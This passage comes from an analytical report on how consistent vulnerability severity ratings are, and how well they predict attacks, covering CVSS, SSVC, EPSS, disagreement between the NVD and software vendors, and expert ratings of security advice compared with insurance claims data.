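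An earlier survey found somewhat better agreement. In 2015, Holm and Afridi had 384 participants score flaws with CVSS version 2. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of those ratings differed in severity from the ones in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), compared with 45% in the table. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since the NVD used only three severity bands for version 2. Most of Holm and Afridi's flaws were chosen at random, so their result suggests that raters also disagree about flaws that weren't picked for being contentious.

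### The same person nine months later

Nine months after their original study, Wunder and colleagues had 59 of the participants score two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them, and 68% changed a severity rating. This inconsistency makes it harder for an organisation to learn how each of its analysts scores, such as whether they count visiting a page as interaction, and adjust for it.

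That figure seems to count everyone who changed at least one of the two ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different band, 27 up and 24 down. So the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

When people scored the same flaws again, they chose the same band as before 57% of the time. Two different people from the main survey chose the same band for those four flaws about 42% of the time. Changing the analyst therefore added fairly little to the disagreement between one analyst's own two scores. An organisation that assigned all its scoring to one person would still get inconsistent scores.

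### Rating a missing mitigation

The flaw with the widest spread of ratings was a missing HTTPOnly flag on a cookie. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie that proves who the user is, and the flag stops scripts on the page from reading it. Without the flag, an attacker who can already run a script on the site can steal the cookie and take over the session. But the missing flag does not help the attacker get the script there.

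The survey item was router software that left the flag out. Seven users rated it "none", 18 "low", 46 "medium", 26 "high" and 2 "critical". One participant who thought the score should be 0 called the omission "a missing mitigation". Under FIRST's rule, a weakness that causes no damage scores 0, so 0 is reasonable if the analyst considers the missing flag alone. An analyst who assumes there is also a cross-site scripting flaw will expect an attacker to steal the session and will choose a much higher score.

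The individual answers fit this explanation. Users split 51 to 48 on whether the attack needs User Interaction, a question that makes sense only for an attack that exploits the missing flag. Forty rated the loss of confidentiality high, 52 low and 7 none. CVSS has no field for recording which second flaw the analyst had in mind.

This part of the survey is closest to rating a safeguard, because the importance of the flag depends on attacks that it does not cause. However, raters do not always disagree about missing protections. The survey's other example was a server that reveals its software version, which helps attackers look up known flaws. It had the best agreement of all eight, with 70% of users choosing "medium". Users could see from the description what leaked, and could score the leak without imagining another attack.

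A few participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One thought this kind of weakness deserved a low rating and chose "physical" as the Attack Vector to get it. A formula does not prevent this, and the resulting score looks as objective as any other.

### Experience, education and reading the instructions

Wunder and colleagues also looked for what made users more likely to give FIRST's answers on the disputed questions. Years of working with CVSS made no measurable difference, and neither did users' own ratings of how well they knew the documents. Users who said they consulted the documents while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better. Users who correctly answered more of seven test questions about the rules also did better.

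Careful people may be more likely to look things up, so the documents did not necessarily cause the difference in accuracy. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy. FIRST instructs users to assume a reasonable worst case when rating damage, but only 65 of the 196 users said they did. Most assumed a realistic scenario. Users in these two groups could agree entirely about a flaw and still report different scores, because they were rating different scenarios.

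Allodi and colleagues had found a benefit from expertise, but they were comparing different people: 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with several years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory seminar, they had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short descriptions, and the researchers compared their scores with those of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS. The experiment left out the Scope metric because even that group was debating it.

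Security knowledge clearly helped. On each of the three questions about damage, both the security students and the professionals had less than half the odds of error of the computer science students. But the professionals were clearly better than the security students only on User Interaction. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), an earlier account of the same experiment, puts the professionals' error rate at 28% on User Interaction and 35% on Attack Complexity. The computer science students were wrong 45% and 47% of the time, respectively, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers.

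Among the professionals, each additional year of experience lowered the odds of error by about 14% on User Interaction and 20% on Privileges Required, with no clear effect on the other five questions. These estimates are rough because only 13 professionals had described their background. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. One student, for example, felt confident about a flaw in Microsoft's fax software but got all seven answers wrong. Overall, participants who felt confident made fewer errors about confidentiality and integrity, but not clearly fewer on the other five questions.

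Differences in the participants and questions help reconcile the two studies. Allodi and colleagues found the largest benefit when comparing people with and without security training, and on the questions about damage. Wunder and colleagues surveyed only people who already used CVSS, and measured their accuracy on questions that were often difficult because of the definitions. An analyst who knows how cross-site scripting works can more easily recognise the damage, but can't work out from that knowledge whether FIRST counts visiting a page as interaction.

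### Testing the formula against its makers

Even if every analyst gave the same eight answers, the score could be a bad summary of them. The maintainers of CVSS created the formula by assigning severity levels to a set of real flaws and hiring mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced those levels. The resulting equation does not match all of them, and it includes a term raised to the 15th power that the specification does not explain.

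Mell and colleagues tested whether the formula nevertheless reflects the maintainers' opinion. They took the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws scored in the NVD and had 12 maintainers compare them in pairs, using their own judgement instead of the official scores. This took each maintainer 3.5 hours on average. A voting procedure then merged their rankings into one. The official scores differed by only 0.13 points on average from a set of scores that fitted the merged ranking, and 65 of the 66 combinations were in the right band.

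This is a good result for the formula, but the test was lenient. Many different sets of scores can fit the same ranking, and the researchers looked for the one closest to the official scores. They did not test the other 2,430 combinations that score above 0. The test also compared expert opinion with an equation built to imitate it. There was no ground truth to measure CVSS against, as NIST (2022), the US standards institute, acknowledged in the abstract of a draft.

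Any two maintainers differed on 22.5% of the pairs on average, and on 14.4% they ranked the two combinations in opposite orders. These were the people responsible for CVSS, and they could see all eight answers, so they could only be disagreeing about how much each answer matters.

One maintainer, who had finished in 43 minutes, agreed to repeat the task. The second ranking differed from the first on 27.9% of the pairs, more than the average difference between two maintainers. Another maintainer had ranked everything backwards. The researchers noticed only because that person disagreed with the rest on 82% of the pairs. If a single expert had done the ranking, the same mistake could have gone unnoticed.

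### Decision trees and CVSS 4.0

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, which an analyst follows to an action such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Its developers at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well analysts agreed before they released the first version. In CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts judged nine flaws, once in the role of the software's supplier and once in the role of an organisation using it.

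| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? | 0.81 |
| How much control does it give them? | 0.68 |
| How exposed is the affected system? | 0.48 |
| How valuable is the product to its supplier? | 0.26 |
| What would it do to the organisation's mission? | 0.15 |
| What would it do to people's safety? | 0.12 |
| Final decision, as supplier | 0.23 |
| Final decision, as user | 0.30 |

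The analysts agreed well about whether attacks were happening, which they could read from a shared fact sheet. They agreed much less about consequences, and their agreement on the final decisions was closer to this lower level. The conditions also favoured agreement. Five of the six analysts had written the system, and CERT/CC calculated the kappas after a meeting in which the analysts discussed their differences and could change their answers.

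The test covered only nine flaws, and these kappas treat small disagreements the same as large ones. On safety, no two analysts differed by more than two steps on a five-step scale. CERT/CC made about ten changes because of the test and dropped the question about the product's value, but it did not repeat the test to see whether agreement had improved.

SSVC and CVSS also rate flaws differently, so SSVC is not simply a more reliable way to produce a CVSS rating. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found kappas of about 0 between the levels the two systems assign to the same flaws, which is unsurprising because they use different criteria.

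CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, addresses the two disputes that can move a flaw's score from 8.8 to 10.0. It replaces Scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. It also divides User Interaction into "passive" and "active", and visiting an infected page counts as passive.

Agreement was high in one test that used the new questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated threats using the 11 basic questions of CVSS 4.0 and ten additional factors. Pairs of raters reached the same severity band 92% of the time. They had first practised on two examples, which few CVSS users do in ordinary work. The 92% is not corrected for chance, and because it describes the combined rating, it cannot show whether the new wording has solved the problem with Scope. A direct test would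 have the same analysts score the same flaws with both versions.

### Why most users still find CVSS useful

Most people who use CVSS know that it is inconsistent. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 169 of the 196 users agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them. Yet 157 of the 196 (80%) found the system helpful for assessing flaws. CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* reports the same attitude among practitioners, who regard CVSS as the best shared way to communicate severity.

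A good argument for this view is that two analysts who report 10.0 and 8.8 can compare their eight answers and see within a minute that they disagree about Scope and User Interaction. If they had given their opinions in words, they might never find out. One participant said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." The scores are also good enough for rough sorting, since 92% of the ratings in the survey were in the published band or the one next to it, though this is a loose test because it usually allows three of the five bands. The 80% is probably too high as well, because the survey excluded people who had stopped using CVSS. None of this supports strict rules based on a single analyst's score, such as a limit of 4 for merchants.

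Another possible defence is that the survey was unrealistic. The participants were unpaid volunteers who spent about half an hour on it and scored from short descriptions. For reflected cross-site scripting, 55 of 97 said they did not know what the affected software did. Analysts at work can examine the product and ask colleagues, and the survey cannot show how much better they would do. It also cannot show whether companies score flaws in their own products leniently, or whether inconsistent scores lead anyone to fix the wrong flaw first. Databases disagree too, but *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that at least one large publisher of scores, Oracle, rated similarly described flaws consistently.

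Speed is a weaker objection, because the participants said they normally spend about five minutes on a flaw. Review by colleagues is more important, because a typical scoring at work involves three people, and more than half of the participants said others always or often check their scores. These checks should remove many slips and some of the day-to-day variation.

But colleagues cannot correct a misunderstanding that most of them share. In the survey, 61% of users gave the wrong answer on Scope for stored cross-site scripting. If three users picked at random from that group of respondents voted independently, the majority would be wrong 66% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong more often.

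## Vulnerability databases compared with each other and with real attacks

The organisations that publish severity scores do so as part of their work and often know the product, unlike the volunteers in the survey by Wunder and colleagues. Every publicly catalogued flaw has an identifier, called a CVE, and the organisation that issues the identifier can also score the flaw. By mid-2025, 458 organisations issued CVEs, including Microsoft and Cisco. Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to have its NVD analysts score every flaw as well, so tens of thousands of flaws have two professional scores.

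### Two professional scores for one flaw

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, published in July 2026, uses 191,009 sets of answers to the eight CVSS questions, collected up to January 2025. The NVD supplied 118,887 sets and the issuers supplied 72,122. Both had answered the questions for 44,180 flaws. For 194 of the 266 issuers with flaws to compare (73%), the issuer's answers for the median flaw differed from the NVD's on at least one question.

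Agreement on all eight questions is a demanding standard. If two analysts agreed on each question 89% of the time, independently of their agreement on the other questions, they would agree on all eight only 39% of the time. But the differences usually changed the final score. Of the 43,997 flaws in the study's main regression, 26,931 (61%) had two different final scores.

The study also gives counts for 20 of the biggest issuers, which show where the differences arise.

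| Question | Share of flaws with different answers | Same, without VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 5% | 5% |
| Attack Complexity | 11% | 12% |
| Privileges Required | 18% | 13% |
| User Interaction | 10% | 11% |
| Scope | 14% | 12% |
| Confidentiality | 26% | 17% |
| Integrity | 22% | 17% |
| Availability | 23% | 17% |

The second column leaves out the vulnerability database VulDB because it distorts the totals. Its confidentiality ratings differed from the NVD's on 82% of the flaws it rated. By contrast, Oracle's ratings differed from the NVD's only five times across 335 flaws.

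The databases agree on Scope 86% of the time, compared with about 52% for the survey's users. This is partly because the survey used flaws chosen to be contentious, and partly because the databases' analysts can see each other's work. In the regression, the odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the issuer had published its score before the NVD did, though only about 2.7 times as high for software vendors. Some issuers likely adopt the NVD's answers when these are already public. If so, some of the agreement in the table is copying and is not evidence of reliability.

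When vendors disagree with the NVD about flaws in their own products, they seem to score them about 0.3 points lower than it does. The study reports that they score them about 1.2 points higher, but this seems to misread its regression. The 1.2 is what being a vendor adds to a constant of −1.5, which gives a predicted difference of about −0.3. A gap that small could arise because vendors have an obvious reason to be lenient about their own products, or because they know those products better.

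### The same description with different scores

The researchers also tested whether each source was consistent with itself. They grouped flaws with identical descriptions and counted a group as divergent if any two flaws in it had different answers. Of the 291 groups, Microsoft's answers diverged in 207 (71%) and the NVD's in 160 (55%).

Flaws with identical descriptions aren't necessarily identical, because some issuers write descriptions from templates. So the researchers repeated the test, requiring the flaws in a group to affect the same product and have the same type of weakness. The share of divergent groups fell to 47% (75 of 159) for Microsoft and 39% (62 of 159) for the NVD. Cisco did much better, with 4 divergent groups out of 41, compared with 9 for the NVD. Some of the remaining divergence must come from real differences that the descriptions leave out, so even 47% probably overstates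 how inconsistent Microsoft's analysts are.

The reason scores differ matters little, though, to a reader who has only the description. *The Flaw Within*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, gives the example of three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product that have the same one-sentence description but NVD scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. An administrator with time to fix only one would pick the flaw scored 9.8, but could not tell from the description what made it worse.

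Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, found eight flaws in the Firefox browser that had each received two or more CVE identifiers, so NVD analysts had scored the same flaw more than once. The scores differed in five of the eight cases, and one flaw was rated "medium" under one identifier and "critical" under another. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate, but templates can't explain these differences.

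The main comparison covered 2,455 Firefox bug reports. Ratings from Mozilla's security team had a moderate rank correlation of 0.62 with those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The ratings in the original bug reports had a correlation of only 0.26 with the NVD's. Developers nevertheless set a priority for 94% of the reports before the security team had assessed them. People who had been reporting Firefox bugs for longer were more likely to rate a flaw differently from the security team, perhaps because experience with ordinary bugs doesn't teach people to judge security flaws.

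### When two different scores are both right

The researchers who compared the NVD's scores with the issuers' asked NVD analysts, six issuers and seven other experts from the group that maintains CVSS why the scores differ. They sorted the explanations into eight causes.

| Cause | How it leads to different scores |
|---|---|
| Different configurations | A Linux distribution switches on a protection that the original software lacks |
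| Different weakness or product codes | Two flaws share a description but are different types of flaw |
| Unpublished reasoning | An issuer explains its unusual answers but not its ordinary ones |
| Clerical error | A wrong or incomplete description reaches the CVE system |
| Thin descriptions | The text doesn't show what access the attacker needs |
| Unequal information | The issuer has seen a working attack and the NVD has not |
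| Different attack paths | One analyst rates the most damaging attack, another combines several |
| Ambiguous rules | Version 3.1 covers two kinds of difficulty with one question |

Only clerical errors are plainly mistakes. In the first case, both scores are correct, because the flaw is less dangerous on a system with the extra protection. Averaging them would give a wrong score for both systems.

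Several causes of disagreement can combine in a single case. One flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, lets an attacker inside a container take over the host machine. The NVD's answers give a score of 8.6, Red Hat's 7.7 and SUSE's 7.5. Red Hat and SUSE, which published the same description of the flaw, considered the attack complex, while the NVD and Canonical, which shared a different description, did not.

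The researchers then asked two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves. Their answers give a score of 7.7, the same as Red Hat's. But Red Hat had called the attack complex and said that it needed no privileges, while the analysts found it simple and said that it needed administrator rights inside the container. These two differences, out of eight answers, cancelled out, so comparing only the final scores would have shown perfect agreement. The analysts may have found the attack simple because they ran it on Ubuntu, Canonical's own system.

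These habits also affect software trained on the scores. The researchers rebuilt a language model that predicts CVSS answers from descriptions and tested it on each issuer separately. Its accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% for Wordfence, which disagrees with the NVD on that question for 957 of 2,132 flaws. The model had presumably learned a convention for what counts as interaction that differs from Wordfence's. Croft and colleagues found that predictive performance fell by up to 77% when they took descriptions from one source and severity ratings from another, though their models predicted poorly to begin with and one combination improved the predictions.

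### The end of the routine second score

Disagreement between the NVD and issuers appears to have fallen sharply since 2025. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the median flaw had at least one difference between the NVD's and the issuer's ratings for 27 of 174 issuers (16%), compared with 48% before. However, this measure counts a flaw with only one score as agreement, on the grounds that users will take the single score as settled. Without this assumption, the earlier figure would be 73%.

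The assumption could also make agreement appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an issuer publishes 100 flaws and the NVD's analysts disagree with it about every flaw they score. If they score 60, the median flaw has a difference between the two scores. If they score only 40, the other 60 are treated as having no difference, so the median is zero and the issuer counts as agreeing with the NVD. The NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024, so some of the apparent improvement may come from missing scores.

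Some evidence suggests a real change. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%, and scores generally disagree less when descriptions are longer. But among descriptions of 10 to 30 words, identical text became more likely to receive different scores.

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding its own score to flaws that the issuer had already scored, because it could not keep up with submissions. These had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, outpacing NIST's staff even though they processed a record 42,000 flaws in 2025. Scoring flaws a second time would have taken time that NIST needed for flaws with no score. The high volume has continued, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's CVE disclosures had passed 100,000.

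Most disagreements will now go unnoticed. If an issuer scores a flaw 6.5 and an NVD analyst would have scored it 9.1, only the 6.5 will be recorded. Users can still email NIST for a second opinion, but mostly those who already doubt a score will ask, so the requests won't show how common disagreement is. If researchers keep counting a single score as agreement, the agreement rates they report will rise just because NIST has stopped checking.

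Scoring a random sample would preserve most of the information with little work. If NIST's analysts scored 400 randomly chosen flaws a year without seeing the issuers' scores, they could estimate the rate of disagreement to within about five percentage points. NIST has an opportunity to add such a sample because it asked in August for public input on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

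### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

Even if the databases agreed perfectly, their scores might not help anyone decide which flaws to fix first. The usual test is whether the scores predict which flaws attackers later exploit.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts this outcome directly by giving each published flaw a probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit it within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which was built using 1,477 facts about each of 192,035 flaws, including its age, the company that makes the software, whether anyone has published code for an attack, and the CVSS answers. Security companies' sensors recorded the days on which someone tried to exploit each flaw. A machine-learning program that combines many small decision trees learned which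 facts tended to precede those attempts.

EPSS recalculates its forecasts daily, so a flaw's estimated probability of being exploited can jump when attack code appears. The published CVSS score normally stays the same because it does not depend on whether anyone is attempting an attack. EPSS does not measure how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation, so a flaw with a 90% forecast may be only a minor nuisance.

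According to a critique by CERT/CC (2022), "exploited" in the data for the second version of EPSS meant that a sensor had detected an attempted attack, whether or not it worked. Only about 10% of catalogued flaws had a signature that the sensors could detect. The sensors were also probably concentrated in ordinary office networks, so the forecasts suited factories and hospitals less well. Later versions use more kinds of evidence, including malware.

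The main alternative is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). In Jacobs and colleagues' data, which ran to the end of 2022, the KEV listed 866 flaws, while the sensors had recorded attempts to exploit 12,243. A rating could therefore look accurate against one record and poor against the other. As CERT/CC argued, both records could be right, since attackers may use different flaws against different organisations.

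### When only 5% of flaws are ever exploited

Jacobs and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, and their own sensors recorded attempts on 6.4%. Because the base rate is so low, even a very good rater has difficulty being right about the flaws they flag as likely to be exploited.

Suppose attackers will exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws, and an expert flags 90% of those 500 and clears 90% of the other 9,500.

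| | Attackers exploit it | They don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert flags it** | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| **Expert clears it** | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged flaws, or 32%, matter. For half of the flags to be correct, the expert would have to flag fewer than 5% of the harmless flaws while still catching 90% of the ones that matter.

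Another problem with CVSS is that it rates so many flaws as serious. About half of all flaws score 7 or more. If attackers exploit 500 out of 10,000 flaws, at most about 10% of the roughly 5,000 high-scoring ones are exploited.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, compares the two systems on about 239,000 flaws. For each rule, it counts how many of the selected flaws had recorded exploitation activity in the following 30 days.

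| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws that the rule catches | Selected flaws that attackers exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS, set to catch about as many | 6% | about the same | 47% |

An organisation using EPSS would have to fix about an eighth as many flaws to get a similar result. The CVSS rule is still better than random selection. It catches 74.6% of exploited flaws, while picking the same number of flaws at random would catch about 51%. By these figures, a flaw that scores 7 or more is nearly three times as likely to be exploited as one that scores less. The 6% is also less poor than it looks. Only about 4% of the flaws in this comparison were exploited, so a rule that selects about half of them could reach at most about 8%.

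A fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. On measures of this kind, a random ranking's score normally equals the share of flaws that were exploited, which suggests that about 2.5% of flaws had exploitation activity in the 30 days.

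### Does EPSS miss most exploited flaws?

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* is much less favourable to EPSS. It compares CVSS, EPSS, the SSVC decision tree and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index uses a neural network and the product's history to estimate whether attackers will exploit a flaw. Kappa was close to 0 for every pair of systems (from −0.01 to 0.03).

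Those kappas make the disagreement look worse than it is. To compare CVSS with EPSS, the researchers divided each scale into ten equal bands and counted a flaw as a match only if it fell in the same band on both, such as a severity between 8 and 9 and a chance of attack between 80% and 90%. Very few flaws have close to an 80% chance of being attacked within a month, so the two could hardly have agreed. Rankings are a fairer comparison, but they also differed a good deal. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. CVSS had so many ties that its "top 20" contained 198 flaws.

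By the time of the study, 13 of the 600 flaws were in the KEV. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine a probability of exploitation below 10% and had no score for another three. Looking only at exploited flaws favours a scale that scores most flaws high, and even one that gave every flaw a 10 would get a perfect result. CVSS had this advantage because it gave more than half of all the flaws a score of 7 or more.

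The study's best-known criticism is based on a larger set, all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV. For each flaw, the researchers looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month before it joined the list and kept the highest. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had reached 50%, and the researchers concluded that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool". Another 275 had no earlier score, which often happens when attackers find a flaw before it is published. Leaving those out raises the share that reached 50% to 26%.

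A perfectly calibrated forecaster could get the same result. Suppose 10,000 flaws fall into three groups:

| Forecast | Number of flaws | Number that attackers exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 48 |
| 15% | 640 | 96 |
| 1% | 9,300 | 93 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **237** |

Every forecast is exactly right on average, yet only 48 of the 237 exploited flaws (20%) had a forecast above 50%. Most of the other exploited flaws came from the large groups in which each flaw had a small chance of being exploited. To raise that 20%, the forecaster would need better information about which flaws in those groups attackers would choose. Raising the probabilities without that information would make the forecasts too high on average.

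The 19.9% doesn't show that the forecasts are badly calibrated, because a test of calibration would also have to include the flaws that nobody attacked. Empirical Security says version 5 is better calibrated than version 4, but neither of its announcements gives a figure for the calibration error.

The criticism still has some force, because many users want early warning. Each flaw had up to 43 monthly EPSS scores before it joined the KEV, but most never reached 50% in that time, so an organisation that waited for that score would have acted on them too late.

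The favourable figures from Empirical Security mostly reflect success at predicting that attackers will keep using the same flaws, which is much easier than predicting which new flaw they will use next. The company records exploitation of about 12,000 flaws *every month*, nearly as many as the earlier sensors recorded in six and a half years. It has added new kinds of evidence since then, but attackers must also be using many of the same flaws month after month.

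Results for new flaws are more modest. The first version of EPSS forecast whether attackers would exploit a flaw within a year, using only what was known when the flaw was published. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) gives its accuracy as 0.838, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one about 84% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Tests of this kind can also overstate accuracy. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) warns that naive evaluations include evidence that appeared only after the triage decision, such as attack code published later.

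### Severity is not the same as risk

Defenders of CVSS can reasonably reply that it was meant to measure severity, not predict attacks, and that a flaw can be severe even if nobody exploits it. By this argument, a weak link between CVSS scores and exploitation is not a failure of the system. CERT/CC noted that the group that maintains CVSS has said people should not rank flaws by the published base scores alone. The system also has optional questions about current threats and the user's own network.

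Companies need to consider both severity and likelihood of exploitation when deciding which flaws to fix first. Suppose one flaw would cost a company $1 million if attackers used it but has a 0.1% chance of exploitation, while another would cost $50,000 and has a 40% chance. The expected losses are $1,000 and $20,000, so the company should fix the less severe flaw first. Using EPSS alone can also mislead, because it estimates only the likelihood of exploitation. A third flaw with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss would rank below the second, even though its expected loss is $100,000.

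But the reply doesn't justify the way many organisations use the scores. A rule to fix everything above 7 treats severity as a measure of urgency, so it's fair to judge the rule by how well it picks out urgent flaws. Four of the eight questions in CVSS also concern how easy an attack would be rather than how much damage it would do, and attackers presumably prefer easy attacks.

The reply also leaves CVSS without a test. If exploitation is the wrong outcome to test it against, the right one is presumably the damage that successful attacks cause, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* identifies the lack of comprehensive data on severity as a major obstacle to research. Without data showing whether attacks on flaws rated 9.8 do more damage than attacks on flaws rated 7.5, the main evidence that CVSS measures severity is the finding by Mell and colleagues that the formula matches the opinions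 of the people who maintain it.

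## Expert ratings of security defences compared with breach and insurance data

Security experts rate defences such as password managers and software updates, and insurers can check which of their customers later had a breach. These expert ratings are the closest precedent for effectiveness ratings of AI safeguards, because safeguards are also defences, whereas CVSS and EPSS rate flaws.

### Forty-one experts and 374 pieces of advice

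Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 374 pieces of security advice and paid 41 experts $1 for each piece they judged. Most were practitioners, such as penetration testers and security engineers, and only three were academics. Three experts judged whether following each piece would make a typical user safer, make no difference or do harm, and estimated the change in risk.

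The experts considered 89% of the advice effective. They also placed 118 pieces of it among the top five things they would tell a user to do.

The paper gives the median estimates for the 49 pieces of advice that users considered hardest to follow. These are some of them:

| Advice | Experts' verdict | Estimated change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use unique passwords | All: effective | 50% lower |
| Use a password manager | All: effective | 50% lower |
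| Use encryption | All: effective | 50% lower |
| Use incognito mode | Majority: effective | 45% lower |
| Use single sign-on | All: effective | 10% lower |
| Encrypt your hard drive | All: effective | 5% lower |
| Use an unbranded smartphone | All: useless | None given |
| Don't change passwords unless someone compromises them | All: harmful | 30% higher |

Experts estimated that "use encryption" halves a user's risk but "encrypt your hard drive" cuts it by only 5%, even though encrypting a hard drive is one of the main ways to use encryption. Ten of the 49 pieces of advice have an estimate of exactly 50%, the highest given. If all ten reduced the same risk independently, a user who followed them would be left with 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the original risk. More likely, the experts had different risks in mind for different pieces of advice, such as a stolen laptop for one and a hijacked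 email account for another.

The last row is the most worrying because all three experts agreed that the practice was harmful, but NIST's 2017 guidelines recommend it. Frequent password changes used to be standard advice, so all three may have learned the same outdated rule.

### High agreement without priorities

The intraclass correlation for the experts' ratings, meaning the share of variation that comes from real differences between the items, was 0.876. Redmiles and colleagues call this "very good" but don't say which form of the statistic they used. A one-way form would suit the design, since different experts judged different items. In that form, a rater's general harshness counts as error.

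It matters more whether 0.876 describes one expert or the average of three. If it describes the average, the Spearman–Brown formula puts a single expert's reliability at about 0.70. If it describes one expert, the average of three would reach about 0.96. (The paper also says that each expert judged 38 items on average, which would mean about four raters per item. A single expert's reliability would then be about 0.64 on the first reading.)

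Even on the more favourable interpretation, the experts could have been unable to tell which advice to prioritise. In a hypothetical set of 100 pieces of advice, 89 each cut risk by exactly 40% and 11 do nothing. Three experts estimate the effect of each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

variance between items = 0.89 × 0.11 × 40² ≈ 157

error variance of the three-expert average = 8² / 3 ≈ 21

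intraclass correlation = 157 / (157 + 21) ≈ 0.88

That is almost the published value, and all of it comes from distinguishing the 11 useless pieces from the 89 useful ones. Any differences between the estimates for the useful pieces are error, so a user who asked for the best five would get five useful pieces at random.

The real ratings have a similar weakness, because near-identical pieces of advice can get very different scores. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)* ranks the same study's advice, with lower scores for higher priorities. "Update devices" is second, with a score of 1.88, while "Install latest OS updates" scores 4.09 and is more than 200 places lower. "Protect devices against power surges" scores 2.70, just behind two-factor authentication at 2.62, but "Protect your computer from power surges" scores 5.16.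 Each expert judged only some of the items, so near-duplicates could have quite different raters, and a statistical method had to estimate the missing ratings.

The study's design partly explains this. Each expert saw only about a tenth of the list, so none of them had to choose between all the items. If each of the 41 experts had five favourites, the group could have up to 205 in total. Experts in earlier studies, who had only 20 items to compare, also put updates and unique passwords near the top. So experts seem to agree on a few of the best measures, but they have more trouble saying which ones a user can safely skip.

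Redmiles and colleagues suggest that this is because nobody can prove a precaution useless, so experts assume that everything helps a little. Redmiles's dissertation, *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, describes experts as "unable or unwilling" to narrow the list.

Experts on company security have the same difficulty. In *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) had 30 practitioners, most with over ten years of experience, rate 20 standard controls (protective measures). The median rating was "effective" for 19 and "very effective" for the other, limits on administrator privileges.

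The practitioners could also name up to three controls as the most effective. The two most popular controls got seven votes each. If all 30 practitioners had picked three controls at random, the most popular control would typically have got about eight votes.

### What the claims data show

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that link security measures to incidents at real organisations, covering 128 variables in total. The strongest predictor of incidents was the organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach. Organisations can shrink it by hardening their systems, for example by closing unused network ports and enforcing secure settings. The second strongest predictor was how quickly the organisation installed security updates.

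A 2021 review concluded that the evidence could not show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour were able to conclude more, mainly because they added reports from insurers and security companies. One of the most detailed is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. It compares companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and warnings of possible claims over the year to November 2021.

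For each control, Marsh McLennan divided the rate of such events among companies without it by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control had events twice as often. The last two columns of the table below follow from the ratio, the share of companies with the control, and the overall event rate of 9.6%.

| Control | Companies that have it | Ratio | Event rate with it | Event rate without it |
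|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| Managing administrator privileges on computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Advanced endpoint security (on laptops and other devices) | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 18% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |
| Sending staff test phishing emails every year | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 16% |
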